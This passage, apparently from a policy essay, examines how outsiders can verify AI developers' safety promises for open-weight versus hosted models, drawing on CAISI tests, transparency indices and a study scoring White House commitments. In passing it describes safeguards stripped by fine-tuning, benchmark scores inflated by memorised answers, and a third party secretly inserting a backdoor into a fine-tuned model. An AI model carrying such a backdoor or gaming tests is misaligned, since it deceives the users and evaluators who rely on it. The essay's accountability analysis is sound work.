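The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has done this several times. When it tested three DeepSeek models in 2025, it ran the weights on its own computers instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that the models performed worse, cost more and were less secure than American ones.

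In one case, CAISI's tests largely supported a developer's claim. Z.AI had called GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model it held back for two weeks, the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On software tests, however, CAISI described it as competitive with the leading open-weight models, which is a weaker claim than Z.AI's.

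CAISI's 2025 report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Any bias CAISI has is probably against Chinese developers, so its criticisms of them call for caution, but its support for Z.AI's claim is more convincing.

Outside tests have also contradicted developers' claims. For example, the safeguards in models designed to resist tampering failed under fine-tuning much sooner than their inventors had reported. Other researchers could show this because they had the weights and could fine-tune the models themselves.

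Outsiders can also choose tests that a developer would rather leave out. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published results for several models on the same benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, beat gpt-oss 50.5 to 42.2 on the cybersecurity test CVE-Bench but lost 49.5 to 40.0 on Cybench, another cybersecurity test.

Repeating a developer's test does not always expose a misleading score, though. A model may have memorised the answers during training, in which case an outsider who asks the same questions will get the same inflated score. To detect this, outsiders need new questions as well as the weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose, found that no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

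Researchers can also learn little from the weights about how a developer made its decisions. Meta says its preparedness reports will list the attacks it used to test a model's refusals, so researchers with the weights and the same questions could repeat those attacks on Muse Spark Open. But the weights would not show whether Meta had rated the model's risk before adding safeguards, or had waited for the harder hacking tests before approving the release.

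A bad result counts as a breach only if the developer promised a better one. CAISI's criticism of the security of DeepSeek's models matters to anyone who uses them, but it would not add to a list of broken promises unless DeepSeek had made a promise about security.

### What outsiders can check about a hosted model

Developers that host their models can make more promises, but many of those promises concern work that only their staff can see. If Meta stopped looking for hackers among the users of Muse Spark 1.3, outsiders might not find out until an employee told them or an attack led investigators back to Meta. After an attack, Meta could still say it had been looking and had missed the attacker.

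Companies could make this easier to check by publishing enforcement figures. In their index, Wan and colleagues give credit to companies that disclose statistics on enforcing their acceptable use policies. If a company that normally closed thousands of accounts a month suddenly closed almost none, outsiders would at least know to ask why. But the index found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release.

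Outsiders can test hosted models too. CAISI, for example, compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Independent researchers face more obstacles. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that unclear company policies can discourage people from reporting flaws because they fear legal action. A researcher who tries to break a downloaded model at least doesn't risk losing access to it.

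The earlier model can take these differences into account together. Suppose the hosted developer has made 20 promises, and outsiders would notice half the breaches of 8 of them but only a tenth of the breaches of the other 12, which concern monitoring. A clean record is then 2.7 times as likely if the developer is reliable as if it is less reliable. Suppose the open-weight developer has made only 8 promises, and outsiders would notice every breach of 3 of them and half the breaches of the other 5. A clean record is then 3.0 times as likely if the developer is reliable.

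On these numbers, the shorter record is slightly more informative, but small changes to them could reverse the result. The open-weight developer has an advantage only if someone does the tests. CAISI has concentrated on prominent Chinese models, and a less prominent model might go largely unexamined even though anyone could download it.

A company that publishes its weights may still disclose little else. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs, two developers of open models, averaged 81 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. The index changed its questions in 2025, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable, but Meta's rivals were scored on the new questions too.

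### Why a promise might be missing

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them under its safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one, so Meta had not broken a promise, even though outsiders lacked information they needed to judge the release.

A promise like this might be missing for three reasons:

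- **Honesty:** The developer knows that it could not keep the promise, so it does not make it.
- **Avoidance:** The developer could keep the promise but doesn't want anyone to hold it to one.
- **Risk moved to others:** The developer leaves the work to the companies that host or adapt the model, or leaves victims to deal with the harm.

Honesty is the best explanation for the lack of a promise to ban people who misuse downloaded copies, since no developer could enforce such a ban. It cannot explain the missing assessment, because Meta could have published one and later promised to do so for future releases. Outsiders cannot tell from the omission alone whether Meta was being evasive, failed to see the need for an assessment, or was unwilling to pay for one.

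Better evidence comes from comparing what the same company promises for its hosted and open-weight models. If the open-weight models lack only the promises that require control over people's copies, honesty is a good explanation for the gap. If the company also leaves out dates, test scores and reports that it could easily provide, it is more likely to be avoiding commitments. An honest developer would probably also say plainly what it can no longer do and offer something it can do instead, such as contacting every known host within 48 hours of deciding that a model is dangerous.

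A company also looks worse if it drops a promise shortly before a release that would have broken it than if it never made the promise. Internal emails would be stronger evidence. Staff warnings that a deadline was technically impossible would point to honesty, while a lawyer's advice to remove the deadline because outsiders could check it would point to avoidance.

Finding out whether a developer has moved the risk to others requires checking what those others agreed to do. If a host promises to monitor its customers, has the staff to do it, and publishes the results, the developer has handed over the work along with the risk, which may be a sensible arrangement. If neither the developer nor the host has promised to do anything, the risk has fallen on the public.

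Casper and colleagues warn that when many companies modify a model in turn, any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger). Suppose one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it and secretly adds a backdoor, and a third sells the result to a bank. If the backdoor causes the bank a loss, the first company may still have kept every promise it made, and the third may never have promised to look for backdoors.

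More than one explanation can apply to the same company. Honesty is a good explanation for why Meta didn't promise to ban users of downloaded copies, since it could not have kept that promise. It doesn't explain why Meta set no deadline for reporting the incidents it learns about, which it could have done. When Meta dropped the list of forbidden uses from Glimmer's licence, it also left each host to decide what its customers may do.

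### How one study scored promises that did not fit

Wang and colleagues faced this difficulty when they scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to the end of 2024. Meta scored 20 points, the same as Amazon, and OpenAI scored highest with 25.

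One commitment was to watermark AI-generated sound and images or otherwise show where they came from. Anthropic did not make models that produced either, so the researchers gave it all four points by default. They acknowledge that many companies met the commitment only because it did not apply to them. This helped make it the highest-scoring of the eight commitments, with an average of 92.2 percent.

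Another commitment was to protect model weights from theft and unauthorised release. Meta scored zero on all three questions, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on which employees could access the weights. The researchers scored each company on its leading model. Meta's was Llama 3.3, and they did not give it points by default even though its weights were already public.

The choice makes a real difference to the scores:

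| Treatment of questions that may not apply | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers scored them | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Leave out watermarking for Anthropic and weight security for Meta | 20 of 26 (77%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Award the points to both companies | 24 of 30 (80%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Leaving out the questions reduces the gap between Meta and Google from 13 percentage points to 3. If Meta instead received the points for them, it would match Google's score of 23.

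Meta still deserves some blame, however. The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which even a company that publishes every model has while it is training the next one. Meta knew the danger, because its first Llama model had leaked a few months before the company signed. Microsoft also publishes the weights of its Phi models, yet it earned two of the three points by describing its security controls. Meta had said it intended to set up a programme to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

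The researchers also report two different average scores for weight security, 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which they list among the companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table. Palantir relies largely on other companies' models, so they may have counted the questions as failed in one version and as not applicable in the other. That mistake would be easy to make in a study with no separate category for questions that don't apply.

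A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. They note that the company might have kept it without telling anyone, so a zero does not prove a breach. It is also uncertain which models the commitments covered. The version that Meta signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so someone has to make that comparison before deciding whether a promise applied.

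Another question fits open developers badly for a different reason. The companies had agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Meta argued that it did this by publishing information about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public, which makes sense if the aim is to share dangerous details safely. But it means that the more a company publishes, the less it has left to share in a way that counts. (Meta still earned three of the four points, mainly because it belonged to an industry group through which companies share such information.)

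Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend commitments that are precise, that fit each company's role, and that the public can verify. A company like Meta could commit to protecting weights until it publishes them, and to disclosing the tests that led it to publish them.

### Three ways to keep a fairer record

The simplest improvement is to divide the number of breaches by the number of promises that came due. One breach among 20 promises is a rate of 5 percent, and one among 8 is 12.5 percent. This stops a company from looking worse merely because it promised more.

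A company with no known breaches has a breach rate of zero whether it made 8 promises or 20, but a clean record on 8 is much weaker evidence that it keeps its promises. The record should therefore also show how high the true breach rate could plausibly be. A company that broke 31 percent of its promises, and was caught every time, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record on 8 promises. For 20 promises, a company that broke 14 percent would have the same chance.

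A company could also lower its breach rate by promising trivial things, such as a monthly newsletter about safety. And people can disagree about what counts as keeping a promise. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, even though they used the same questions.

A second remedy is to add a column for things that a company has not promised. This requires a list of safety measures drawn up by someone other than the company, and a note of whether the company could carry out each one. For Muse Spark Open and its hosted sibling, part of the record might look like this:

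| Safety measure | Promised? | Could Meta do it? | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban people who misuse downloaded copies | No | No | No breach is possible |
| Publish the full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open | Yes, "soon" | Yes | Whether the report exists, but not whether it is late |
| Report the incidents it learns about by a deadline of its own | No | Yes | A promise Meta could have made |
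| State how much fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand | No figure at release | Yes | A claim Meta could have made |
| Watch for hackers using Muse Spark 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Very little, unless Meta publishes evidence |

This column would have shown the missing assessment in 2025. Meta's promise the following year to publish such reports would also have counted in its favor, whereas in a simple count of breaches the promise could only have counted against Meta, if it then failed to publish one. Companies could help by listing their commitments in one place. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about it.

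Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. A list designed for hosted services will leave open-weight developers with many blanks they could never fill. Wan and colleagues partly avoid this by asking about business and consumer use only through channels where the developer has data. But they also ask for the geographic spread of "all forms of downstream use", which an open-weight developer could not measure for copies running on other people's machines.

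The third remedy is to record harm as well as broken promises. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. A list of breaches could leave out this harm entirely, because it can occur without any developer breaking a promise. Recording outcomes would also expose promises that companies kept but that achieved little. In the White House study, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

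Outcomes are the hardest of the three to record fairly. Even if investigators could trace every attack to a model, popular models would be involved in more incidents, and careful developers would report more abuse. Comparing companies would require knowing roughly how many people use each model and how hard anyone has looked for harm. Nobody has good figures on either for downloaded copies.

The column for missing promises is probably the best place to start, because researchers can fill in most of it from public documents and it separates what a developer cannot do from what it has chosen not to promise. The breach rate can go beside it, with n shown so that readers can see how little a zero might mean. The table should include harm figures where someone has collected them and "unknown" elsewhere, since a zero would suggest that somebody had looked for harm.
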